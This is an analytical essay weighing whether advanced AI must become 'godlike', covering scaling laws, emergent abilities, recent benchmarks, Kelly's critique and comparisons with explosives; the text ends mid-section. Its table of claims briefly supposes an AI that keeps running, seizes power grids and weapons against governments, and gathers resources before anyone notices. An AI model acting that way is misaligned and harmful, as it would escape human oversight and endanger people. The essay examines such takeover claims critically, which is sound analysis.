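# Must Advanced AI Become Godlike? The Arguments For and Against Unlimited Machine Capability

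## What does it mean to say that advanced AI will become godlike?

Godlike AI is a loose name for a hypothetical AI so far beyond human ability that people compare it to a god. The idea appears in predictions of abundance, in which AI cures diseases and ends scarcity, and in predictions of extinction, in which nobody can stop it. Some writers go further and hold that AI must reach this state once it has enough computing power, or even that it will escape limits that physicists now regard as laws of nature.

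### Compute, AGI and superintelligence

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. Better algorithms get the same result with fewer operations, so researchers also speak of effective compute, which is the amount older methods would have needed for that result.

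*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates how fast effective compute grows. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Multiplied together, these factors give 11.25, which the report rounds down to ten. A decade at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. Every factor is uncertain, so the product could be much too high or much too low.

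In the same report's working definitions, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as the median human at most mental tasks, and superintelligence is a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually all of them. Genewein and colleagues illustrate the second definition by imagining tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. (The cut-off date stops the experts from winning by building a superintelligence first.) A superintelligence would reliably beat them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. Programs such as AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, do not qualify because they excel in only one domain. This is a very high standard, but a system that met it would be more like an enormous, fast research institute than a god.

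### Four claims under one word

People who call future AI godlike may mean any of four things.

| Claim | What it asserts | What such an AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman | AI will exceed humans at virtually all mental tasks | Solve in a year a problem that would occupy a whole scientific field for ten |
| Dominance | AI could overpower humanity if it came to a conflict | Keep running, and seize power grids and weapons, while every government tries to stop it |
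| Near-unlimited | AI could do almost anything that physics allows, and soon | Halt ageing, rebuild matter atom by atom and restore the preindustrial climate within a few years |
| Transcendence | AI would escape limits now counted as laws of physics or mathematics | Send a message faster than light, or determine for every possible computer program whether it will ever stop |

None of these claims entails the next. A system that beats every team of specialists at mental work would satisfy the superhuman claim even if it ran in a data centre whose owners controlled the electricity. Whether it could win a conflict would depend on whether it could get money, machines, people willing to act for it, and enough time before anyone noticed. Skill at mental tasks would help it get all of these, but would not guarantee that it got any of them.

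The step from dominance to near-unlimited ability fails for a simpler reason. Humans can overpower every other large animal on Earth, but they cannot stop ageing or control the weather. Winning a conflict requires an advantage over one opponent, while curing ageing requires that a cure exists and that somebody can find it. Near-unlimited ability does not imply transcendence either, because it is still limited by the laws of physics. An AI that could build every machine those laws permit still could not build a perpetual-motion machine. Transcendence requires the extra premise that the laws are mistaken or that enough thinking can suspend them.

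The power to overpower humanity also does not require a full range of mental skills. An AI with serious gaps in its skills might still have that power if it ran in enough copies or controlled the right weapons.

Each claim also has a weak and a strong form. For example, "AI could become superhuman" is true if nothing prevents it, while "AI must become superhuman" is true only if it happens in every possible future, including those in which the money runs out, the methods stop improving or governments halt development. A strong argument for "could" may therefore give no support to "must". A writer who finds no barrier between present machines and some far greater ability can easily make the mistake of concluding that AI is bound to reach it.

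### Who speaks of gods, and in what sense

The idea of godlike AI goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design machines better than itself. The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularized the idea of a technological Singularity. In mathematics, a singularity of this sort is growth that becomes infinite in a finite time, which is partly why the term has godlike overtones. Genewein and colleagues point out that people now use the word for any very rapid take-off, even if growth never becomes infinite, and that growth in finite natural systems typically levels off long before it reaches infinity.

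Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI startups, put "God-like AI" in the title of a Financial Times essay in April 2023. Longreads' *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023) quotes his warning that it "could be a force beyond our control or understanding", which is a worry about dominance. His definition of the technology is more modest, and a machine could meet it without being superintelligent. According to *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, a summary of the essay by the investment firm Marcellus, he equates God-like AI with AGI, which he describes as a computer system that can generate new scientific knowledge and perform any task that humans can.

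Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, means something else by a godlike AI. He discussed "God AI" in a podcast interview of 8 January 2026, No Priors' *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics, and Refuting the "AI Bubble" Narrative*. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth* gives his definition as a system that understands human language, the genome, molecules, proteins and physics "all supremely well". Huang said that no researcher had any reasonable ability to create it. He guessed that it would come someday, but on "biblical" or "galactic" timescales, as The News International's *'God AI' on the horizon* reports. Eight months later he announced on X that AGI had arrived, according to Duprey's *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"* (2026). By Huang's account, then, what Hogarth calls God-like AI already exists, while God AI is still immeasurably far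 off. Huang sells the chips on which AI runs and has an interest in how people see its dangers, so his timescale is weak evidence. But his usage shows that two people can mean very different things when they compare AI to a god. Even the God AI he describes would not have to break any physical law.

The DeepMind report comes from people who are trying to build very capable AI (co-author Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind), and it rejects the literal reading. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts large collectives of AI systems, and that progress might keep accelerating over the coming years. But they write that superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", for several reasons. Physics limits how fast signals travel and computers calculate, how much information a region of space can hold, and how little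 energy it can take to erase information. Experiments on organisms, economies or the weather have to run in real time wherever simulation is too crude to replace them. Building things takes time, energy and material, and some logically possible arrangements of matter are physically impossible. Measurements have finite precision, which limits both prediction and control. Some problems require impractical amounts of computation, and others are logically impossible for any program to solve.

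If those laws hold, the list refutes the transcendence claim. It is a much weaker objection to the near-unlimited claim because, as the authors acknowledge, the limits do not readily show whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the preindustrial climate. All three might be possible, but the report argues that nobody can infer this from intelligence alone.

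### Kevin Kelly's charge

The best-known attack on the whole picture came from the technology writer Kevin Kelly in 2017. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website The Technium, he argued that the expectation of a superhuman takeover rests on five assumptions without evidence:

- AI is already getting smarter than humans at an exponential rate.
- Engineers will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence like the human one.
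- Human intelligence can run in silicon.
- Intelligence can expand without limit.
- An exploding superintelligence could solve most of humanity's problems.

The first three assumptions on Kelly's list bear mostly on the superhuman claim, and the last two on the near-unlimited claim. An argument that AI will surpass humans does not have to assume that intelligence is limitless, so a reader can accept Kelly's objections to the last two assumptions and still reject his claim that superhuman AI is a myth.

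Kelly's central objection is that intelligence combines many kinds of thinking, each with its own range. He rejects the common picture of a single scale like loudness, with a mouse at the quiet end, a genius further up and AI beyond the top. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by general intelligence. If Kelly is right, "smarter than humans" has no meaning.

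He is right that nature supplies no such scale. Researchers can construct one, however, and Legg and his co-author Marcus Hutter did so in 2007. Their score for an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every task μ that a computer could simulate, V is the total reward that the agent can expect in that task, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Simple tasks therefore count for more. The result is a single number that summarises a great many abilities without assuming that they rise and fall together. Nobody can compute it exactly, though, and a critic may always ask for different weights, so it answers Kelly only in part.

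A stronger reply does not need a common scale. Suppose that an AI does better than a person on every dimension that matters for some purpose, such as running a company or designing a weapon. Then the AI is better overall however those dimensions are weighted, as long as no weight is negative. The choice of weights matters only if each side is better on some dimension. Abilities irrelevant to the purpose don't count. Squirrels are better than humans at finding acorns, for example, but that doesn't help them keep land that humans want. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of such objections, makes the related point that even if intelligence is a collection of task-specific tricks, a machine that mastered the collection would still be dangerous.

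Kelly replies that engineering involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. That holds when resources are fixed, but more resources can improve every ability at once. Many specialists can also work together as one system, which the DeepMind definition of superintelligence allows. Kelly observes that no single machine beats an average human at every physical task, although machines as a class do. A worker whose job is at stake, or an army facing the machines, has to contend with the whole class.

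AI results have since weakened several of Kelly's doubts. He predicted hundreds of new kinds of artificial thinking, "none that will be general purpose", but by late 2026 general-purpose models were doing research mathematics, software engineering and security work. Genewein and colleagues list, among other results, a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and a proof, written in the proof-checking language Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing. AI also translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating system. Kelly had asked what evidence there was that human intelligence is not already the maximum. Proofs that human specialists had failed to find are such evidence, at least in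 mathematics.

Kelly's doubt about exponential growth has fared better. When he asked Kurzweil for evidence, Kurzweil answered that AI rises by levels, each of which takes exponentially more computation and complexity than the one before. On that account, ability rises steadily while the resources it requires grow exponentially. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that benchmark scores have recently improved at an accelerating pace, but they leave open whether tenfold more effective compute each year will bring linear growth in ability, exponential growth or something in between. AI's abilities also remain uneven, and they expect that it may remain far above humans at some tasks and below them at others. Success in mathematics doesn't answer Kelly's objection to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that lack of intelligence is all that holds progress back, because mathematical proofs don't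 require laboratory work.

### Does it matter that the idea resembles religion?

Kelly concluded that the superhuman AI god was a religious idea and not yet a scientific one. He compared its believers to the cargo cults of Micronesia, whose members prayed for the return of the aircraft that had brought goods during the Second World War. The likeness is real and comes partly from what people hope for. Hogarth's younger sister died of a brain tumour in 2015 while her family waited for a treatment. He writes in the closing passage of his essay, reproduced in the forum post *FT We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, that he understands why people want to believe.

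But a motive for believing something doesn't show whether it is true. People hoped to fly for centuries before they built working aircraft. Kelly's comparison has the same weakness, since the cargo planes were real and the islanders were wrong about what would bring them back. People can also have a motive to disbelieve, for example if they like to think of human minds as the highest product of nature. The comparison can still help readers identify suspicious prophecies, such as those that have no date or are repeated unchanged after every failed date. Kelly allowed that he could be wrong and that the chance of a singularity was greater than zero.

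People may also treat an AI as a god when it has no godlike powers. In *ASI as the New God*, Uyar (2024) compares superintelligence with the traditional attributes of divinity. He predicts that many people would regard it as all-powerful and infallible, although he says unlimited power is "a trait it cannot possess". He gives the example of pocket calculators, whose answers almost nobody checks. If he is right, widespread awe at a future AI would be poor evidence of what it can do.

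### The steps that the strong claim needs

To get from present AI to a machine that can do almost anything, an argument has to establish five steps:

1. Compute keeps growing by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).
2. At some point the growth brings abilities of a new kind, beyond better scores on old tasks.
3. AI improves AI, and each improvement makes the next one easier or faster.
4. Ability at mental tasks turns into power over the physical and social world.
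5. No ceiling intervenes before the AI can do nearly everything that physics allows.

The evidence for them is uneven. Genewein and colleagues can extrapolate from a long record of compute growth, but they have no historical precedent for self-improvement and say it might explode, fizzle out or do anything in between. Besides the permanent limits, they name seven possible bottlenecks: a shortage of training data, rising costs, inadequate current methods, research that gets harder as it advances, an inability to form new concepts, the difficulty of evaluating systems better than their evaluators, and a deliberate slowdown. They leave open how much each one matters.

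The weaker claims need fewer steps. AI could become superhuman through more compute and better methods even if self-improvement soon stalled, and it could become dangerous well below any ultimate ceiling. The near-unlimited claim needs all five steps, so doubts about them compound. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Someone who says that AI *must* become godlike has to give each step a 100 per cent chance. The transcendence claim would need a sixth step, from doing everything that physics allows to doing what it forbids, and progress on the other five could not provide it.

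## Does more computing power bring changes in kind?

Many people who expect godlike AI rely on the old principle that enough quantity turns into quality. Today's systems get better at familiar tasks as engineers give them more compute. They expect that after compute grows by enough further orders of magnitude, perhaps twelve, the new systems will differ from today's in kind. We could then infer nothing about the new systems from the weaknesses of present ones, and they might be able to do almost anything.

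The principle is true of many things, but the people who first stated it claimed much less.

### Hegel, Engels and boiling water

In *Science of Logic*, Hegel argued that a thing can grow or shrink within some range and remain what it is, until it reaches a point where a further change in amount gives it a new quality. He called a series of such points a nodal line, and held that the change in quality at each point is sudden even though the amount changes gradually.

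Engels, in *Dialectics of Nature*, turned this into a law of nature. Changes of quality, he wrote, "can only occur by the quantitative addition or subtraction of matter or motion". A change in quality therefore requires a change in quantity, but it doesn't follow that a change in quantity is sufficient, let alone that adding enough of something will produce whatever quality one has in mind. Engels also wrote that the change happens in a manner exactly fixed for each case. For example, a platinum wire starts to glow at a definite current, and each extra carbon atom with its two hydrogens turns one paraffin into another. Chemists had to learn these facts by studying wires and paraffins, because no one could derive them from the general law.

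His best-known example, which he took from Hegel, is water. Heating a kilogram of it from 20 to 100 °C at sea level takes about 335 kilojoules and only makes it hotter. It then stays at 100 °C while another 2,260 kilojoules turn it into steam with more than 1,600 times the volume, because the molecules now have enough energy to escape their neighbours' attraction. This is a change in kind, since steam spreads through any container and can drive a piston, which liquid water in an open pan cannot do at any temperature.

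Physicists can explain why water boils and measure the temperature at which it does, which varies with pressure. They also know that with further heating the steam gets hotter, its molecules break apart at some thousands of degrees, and eventually the atoms lose their electrons. There are only a few such changes, and energy is conserved throughout. A change in kind also doesn't have to be an improvement. Hegel himself noted that a thing can be "destroyed by the mere alteration of its magnitude".

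### More is different

The modern version comes from the physicist Philip Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972). Anderson accepted that the same fundamental laws govern all ordinary matter, but denied that anyone could work out from those laws how large collections of particles would behave. An ammonia molecule, with four atoms, turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, twice as heavy, does so a tenth as often. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never does, so it can stay left-handed or right-handed, a property that ammonia lacks. Superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, is a more striking example, because physicists took 30 years to explain it after they knew every law they needed.

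Anderson's argument partly supports people who expect surprises from AI, since a far larger system may have properties that nobody could have predicted by studying a small one. But if nobody can deduce those properties in advance, nobody can deduce that they will include near-unlimited power. The argument doesn't support the transcendence claim either. Anderson wrote that the symmetry laws in his examples were "not repealed, but broken", meaning that an individual crystal or molecule can be less symmetrical than the laws of physics while obeying them completely.

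In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2021 that adding computing power might change intelligence in kind, as adding heat turns water into steam. He reasoned that human brains look much like rat brains, only far bigger, so scaling up a basic working brain seems to be enough to get human intelligence. One of his readers replied that a Stone Age builder could pile up rocks forever without getting a skyscraper, because a skyscraper needs steel, and nobody discovers steel by piling up rocks. Adding more of something sometimes changes it in kind and sometimes doesn't. We can't tell which is true of AI from these analogies, or from comparisons with gunpowder and nuclear weapons, so the record of language models is better evidence.

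### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting text. At each point it gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of very different sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They found that loss fell along a smooth curve as compute *C* grew:

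L ∝ C^(−0.05)

This held over eight orders of magnitude, provided they used the compute efficiently. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. The returns diminish severely. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2²⁰), and a trillion times the compute would still leave a quarter of the loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, a 2026 paper that surveys later measurements, finds an exponent near 0.05 in nearly all of them when researchers fit a curve of this simple form.

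The simple form can't hold forever, because some of what people write is unpredictable even to a perfect model. A better formula is L = aC^(−b) + c, where c is the loss that no model can avoid. OpenAI fitted this formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss.

Kaplan and colleagues also tried to guess where progress would stop. Two of their trends contradicted each other at around 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and they conjectured that language models of this type might reach their best possible performance near that point. Google's PaLM used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, so developers have probably gone far beyond the whole range of the earlier guess. AI kept improving anyway, so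 predicting a ceiling from a curve can be as mistaken as predicting endless improvement.

The 2020 curve is now partly out of date. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, in which models practise on tasks, have begun to use as much compute as text prediction, or more. Models also give better answers when they reason for longer during use. The loss on ordinary text does not measure the gains from either.

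Even in 2020, a model's loss was a poor guide to what it could do. A model that starts getting the final number right in algebra problems has gained a valuable ability, but its average loss hardly changes because most words on a page of algebra follow from grammar and habit. Kaplan and colleagues saw this and quoted Anderson's title, "More Is Different." They compared loss to the growth of an economy, which can be smooth in total without showing which inventions produced it.

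### How smooth gains can produce sudden abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected examples of abilities they called emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them and larger models have them, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Performance typically stays near chance over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rises sharply. GPT-3 began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps helped it with mathematical word problems only above about 10²³ FLOP.

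Sceptics may mistake a lack of computing power for a flaw in a model's design. Even at its largest size, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the design might be at fault. PaLM, which had a broadly similar design but used about eight times as much compute, later did better than chance.

A model's test results can jump suddenly even when its underlying skill improves gradually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which the skill is z = a log s + b, where s is the model's scale, and the model passes a test when z exceeds some threshold. The skill rises steadily, but the result goes from fail to pass all at once. In the same way, a high jumper who improves by a centimetre a month can fail at two metres for years and then clear it.

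Tasks with many steps produce a similar effect. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one error ruins the result, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 30 steps | Steps it can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | about 7 |
| 95% | 21% | about 14 |
| 99% | 74% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 97% | about 693 |

A rise from 90 to 99 per cent per step looks modest, but it takes a 30-step task from almost certain failure to probable success. (This assumes that errors are independent and that the model never notices and repairs one. Good agents do notice some of them.)

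Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of the reported jumps arose in this way. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), describes the evidence. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave GPT-3 partial credit for arithmetic answers that were nearly right, most of the suddenness disappeared. Larger test sets revealed small successes in models that had seemed to have none. They also produced artificial "emergence" in image-recognition networks by choosing a suitable measure. Wei and colleagues had already raised the problem. In six of their tasks, loss was improving at model sizes where accuracy was still flat.

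A rough calculation shows how scoring whole answers can make gradual improvement look like a sudden leap. Berti and colleagues cite results for three-digit addition in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. If each answer has three digits and the model's errors on them are independent, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of those scores, or about 22, 43 and 93 per cent. The first step adds 21 percentage points while roughly doubling the model's size, and the second adds 50 while making it 13 times larger. Accuracy per digit therefore rises less for each doubling in size in the second step than in the first.

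### Does it matter if the jump comes from the measure?

A sudden jump on a pass-or-fail measure often matters a great deal, because many practical tasks are pass-or-fail too. A customer who needs a working program has little use for one in which 27 of 30 parts work. An employer will keep the human staff if an agent finishes 4 per cent of its assignments, but may not if it finishes 74 per cent. Some cyberattacks succeed only if every stage does. Smooth progress in the laboratory can therefore have sudden effects on the economy or a conflict.

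A jump in a model's success rate from 4 to 74 per cent matters less when the results are easy to check. A model that succeeds 4 per cent of the time has about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success in 54 independent attempts. If a program can identify the right answer, as a proof checker can in mathematics, then the model could already solve the problem through repeated attempts, and greater reliability only reduces the number it needs. The jump is as important as it looks where the first failure alerts an enemy or kills a patient, because there is no second attempt.

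### Are some of the jumps real?

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and his co-authors allowed that some real discontinuities might exist. Berti and colleagues think the critique went too far. Partial credit can also be misleading. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one digit wrong, but it is off by 7,000. In some tasks, such as translation from French to English, performance jumped even on measures that give partial credit.

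Several newer experiments looked for jumps without using pass-or-fail scores. Du and colleagues tracked models of three sizes during training and found that performance on four tests stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain value. They concluded that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point" (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025).

Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues that comes closer to the standard set by boiling water, because it has a mechanism. The researchers mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. Below a critical share of biographies, a model memorised almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Above that share, it began to learn them. Model size had a similar threshold. A model has limited capacity, and training allocates that capacity to whatever reduces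 the loss most, so rare facts aren't learned until learning them reduces the loss more than other uses of the same capacity. The transition also appears in the loss, so it can't be an artefact of pass-or-fail scoring.

Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They trained 200 to 250 small models at each of several sizes on counting and addition, with different random starting points. Near the size at which the ability appears, the models fell into two distinct groups, one that learned the task and one that didn't. As size increased, the chance that a model would learn the task rose smoothly. A laboratory that trained only one model at each size would see a sudden jump in ability. The jump would be real for those models, but the size at which it occurred would depend partly on chance.

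Performance changes more smoothly across large collections of models. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed two snapshots of a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. This evidence is weaker than one would expect from samples this large, because the models differed in their training data and methods. If each model family improves abruptly at a different size, the average across families will still rise gradually. But averaging over many abilities has the same effect within a single system, whose overall performance can improve gradually even if each ability appears suddenly at a different point.

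This probably explains why *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, concludes that general capabilities tend not to make large, sudden jumps, even though performance on single tasks sometimes does. Most of the reported jumps on single tasks were 50 percentage points or less. For an AI to become superhuman at everything overnight, it would have to cross a great many thresholds at once, or its developers would have to make an unusually large leap in computing power or method.

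A sudden jump on a graph may also be the wrong evidence to look for. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), whose view Berti and colleagues largely adopt, want evidence that a model's internal workings have reorganised, so that a new and simpler mechanism explains its behaviour. Researchers have begun to find such mechanisms for a handful of abilities, but have not yet tested most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues listed.

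### The benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Recent results show both sudden jumps and gradual improvement. FrontierMath is a collection of hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

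The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports scores of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

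The same progress looks far less dramatic on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to a data insight that Epoch AI published in September 2026. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gives GPT-6 Astra 169 points and Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174. That put Fable 5.2 ahead of the earlier trend, but the five-point gap between the models equals only about four months' progress at the usual pace. The share of freelance projects done to a professional standard roughly doubled between the same two models.

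Two features of benchmarks make progress look more dramatic than it is. Researchers design a new test to be just beyond the best current models, so scores start near zero, and a short period of ordinary progress can carry models through the whole range. Scores also can't exceed 100 per cent, so a benchmark on which they have risen from 5 to 97.6 can show little further improvement, and its steep curve can't continue.

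Mathematical research has no such maximum score, and progress there has accelerated sharply. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis by the LessWrong user djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, which was more than in 1992 to 2025 combined, when the record for a single year was four.

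This is the strongest candidate in the recent record for a change in kind, but it is also compatible with a smooth rise in ability. Famous open problems are those that the best humans have tried and failed to solve, so many of them lie above the highest human level. An AI well below that level solves none of them, while one that rises somewhat above it can solve many that have accumulated over decades. The rate may fall once the easier problems are gone, or rise if the models keep improving quickly. The count isn't enough to predict which will happen, and neither outcome would show that every problem has a solution within reach.

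### A billion copies

Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question whether enough scaling would bring qualitative leaps. They accept that some apparent leaps may come from the choice of measure. They also note that compute does not translate simply into intelligence, since brute force alone failed in chess and almost every other serious domain, where progress came from searching more cleverly. For some types of problem, extra compute barely helps.

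If developers build AGI, they could, with enough compute, run millions or billions of copies, each orders of magnitude faster than a person. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that this would be the step to superintelligence, even if each copy remained at the human level.

The numbers are not outlandish if present trends last. For every AI instance that can run today, another decade of growth in effective compute would allow more copies than there are people on Earth. Even if investment doesn't rise, by one estimate the cost of a fixed AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

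Copies of an AI also have advantages over a crowd of humans. An engineer can copy an AI's memory along with its program, so one expert can become a million without each copy having to be trained. The copies can share what they learn directly, and the director of an organisation staffed by copies could in effect talk to every employee at once.

Running more copies of an AI helps less when the work has to happen in order. If a tenth of a project consists of steps that must follow one another, and any number of workers can share the rest, a billion workers will finish it at most ten times as fast as one worker would, because the sequential tenth still takes just as long. If every copy also thinks a hundred times faster, the gain can approach a thousandfold, provided that the sequential steps consist of thinking and not of waiting for something to grow or dry.

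Identical copies may also make identical mistakes. Asking a million of them to check a proof is of little use if they all have the same blind spot. Human organisations benefit from differences between their members, and Genewein and colleagues list as an open question how far a uniform collective could get similar benefits. Developers could train the copies for different specialities, which should help.

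Neither difficulty defeats the argument. A well-organised population of fast artificial scientists would differ from one human scientist at least as much as a modern economy differs from a single farmer, and it could plausibly count as superhuman. The argument assumes that human-level AI exists and that its owners can supply the chips and electricity. Genewein and colleagues think the main question about scaling is whether people can sustain it for long enough.

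### New abilities have limits too

Water can drive a steam engine only once it boils, and even then engineers can calculate the largest share of heat that the engine could turn into work. If it takes in heat at 100 °C and releases waste heat at 20 °C, that share is 1 − 293/373 (using temperatures in kelvins), or about 21 per cent.

The gains in the table of 30-step tasks are similar. A tenfold cut in the error rate lets a model complete tasks about ten times as long. That could transform an industry, but the tasks still have a finite length. A billion fast copies could do in a month what now takes a profession decades, but they would still need a method that works. Supporting the near-unlimited claim would require showing that changes in kind keep coming and that they remove particular obstacles, such as whatever makes ageing hard to stop. Neither Engels's law nor Anderson's essay gives any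 reason to expect that.

More computing power can overcome only those limits that depend on the amount of compute. GPT-3's failure to tell two meanings of a word apart was evidently one of these, since a larger model overcame it. No amount of compute will change the speed of light. Curing ageing and predicting the weather probably depend partly on compute, but nobody can determine how much from general claims about quantity and quality.

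## What does the comparison with explosives show?

Explosives improved slowly for about a thousand years, and then in August 1945 a single bomb destroyed most of a city. People who expect AI to change in kind therefore often cite nuclear weapons. If AI follows the same course, today's systems are like gunpowder, and we can learn little from them about what comes later.

This argument often confuses three comparisons. In the first, AI developers accumulate more of what they already have, like adding gunpowder to a pile. In the second, they find something as far beyond present methods as nuclear energy is beyond chemical energy. In the third, they reach a critical mass, as uranium or plutonium does when there is enough of it to sustain a chain reaction. Someone who confuses these may conclude that a big enough pile will suddenly become millions of times more powerful, but adding more gunpowder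 doesn't have that effect.

### A bigger pile of gunpowder

In the 2021 discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a reader imagined a military engineer in Constantinople in 1400 who has seen gunpowder weapons improve for two centuries. The engineer warns that they will one day destroy cities and end civilisation, and he calls for a Gunpowder Safety Committee. The reader granted that the engineer was partly right, since nuclear weapons exist, but argued that the committee could have done nothing useful, because nobody had discovered uranium or had any idea what an atom was like. In the same scenario, a more practical colleague worries that Ottoman cannon will soon be able to break the city's walls, as they did in 1453.

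Another reader on Astral Codex Ten, who had done some AI research at college, compared the learning algorithms of the time to a tube of gunpowder, which will never get you to space. The reader admitted that nobody could prove this about AI. For rockets we can work it out. A rocket's final speed is

v = u ln(m₀/m₁)

where u is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ its mass with fuel and m₁ its mass without. Getting into orbit takes about 9,400 metres per second, including losses to gravity and air. Gunpowder exhaust leaves at roughly 800 metres per second, so the rocket would have to weigh about 127,000 times as much full as empty. With hydrogen and oxygen, whose exhaust leaves at about 4,400 metres per second, the ratio is between 8 and 9.

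Adding gunpowder always makes the rocket faster, but each equal gain in speed multiplies its mass again, so the rocket becomes absurdly large long before it can reach orbit. With a better fuel, reaching orbit is routine. Scaling laws have a similar shape, since each further cut in a language model's loss also multiplies the compute required. But we can't tell from them how far AI has to improve, or whether current methods are more like gunpowder or hydrogen. AI has since advanced to research mathematics, much further than the comparison suggested in 2021. Developers achieved this partly by changing their methods, for example by training models on tasks as well as text.

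One reader replied to the gunpowder comparisons by mentioning fuel-air explosives and quoting the saying that "quantity has a quality all its own". These weapons scatter a cloud of fuel and then ignite it, using oxygen from the air instead of carrying their own. Petrol burned in air releases nearly ten times as much energy per kilogram as TNT. But that gain comes from a cleverer design, so it is an odd example of what quantity can do.

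The other, much better reply is that a good enough neural network might invent a better neural network, whereas no amount of gunpowder will invent the fission bomb. This is I. J. Good's idea of a machine that designs its own successor, which Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls recursive self-improvement. It is a real difference between AI and every explosive. But an AI can design far better successors only if far better designs are possible. Chemists could have worked on gunpowder for another thousand years without getting a millionfold gain from chemical bonds. Physicists got that gain because atomic nuclei already held the energy.

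### From chemical to nuclear energy

Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting project AI Impacts, has done the most careful work on how abrupt the nuclear jump was. Grace (2015), in *What’s up with nuclear weapons?*, compares how much energy various materials store:

| Material | Source of energy | Megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | Chemical | 3 |
| TNT | Chemical | 4.6 |
| Petrol | Chemical | 44 |
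| Hydrogen | Chemical | 142 |
| Tritium | Radioactive decay | 584,000 |
| Uranium | Fission | 80,600,000 |

Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons that bind atoms together. Fission splits the nucleus, where the forces are far stronger, and a kilogram of uranium holds about 17 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. Tritium, the weakest nuclear fuel in the table, holds more than a thousand times as much energy per kilogram as hydrogen, the best chemical fuel, and nothing in the table falls between them.

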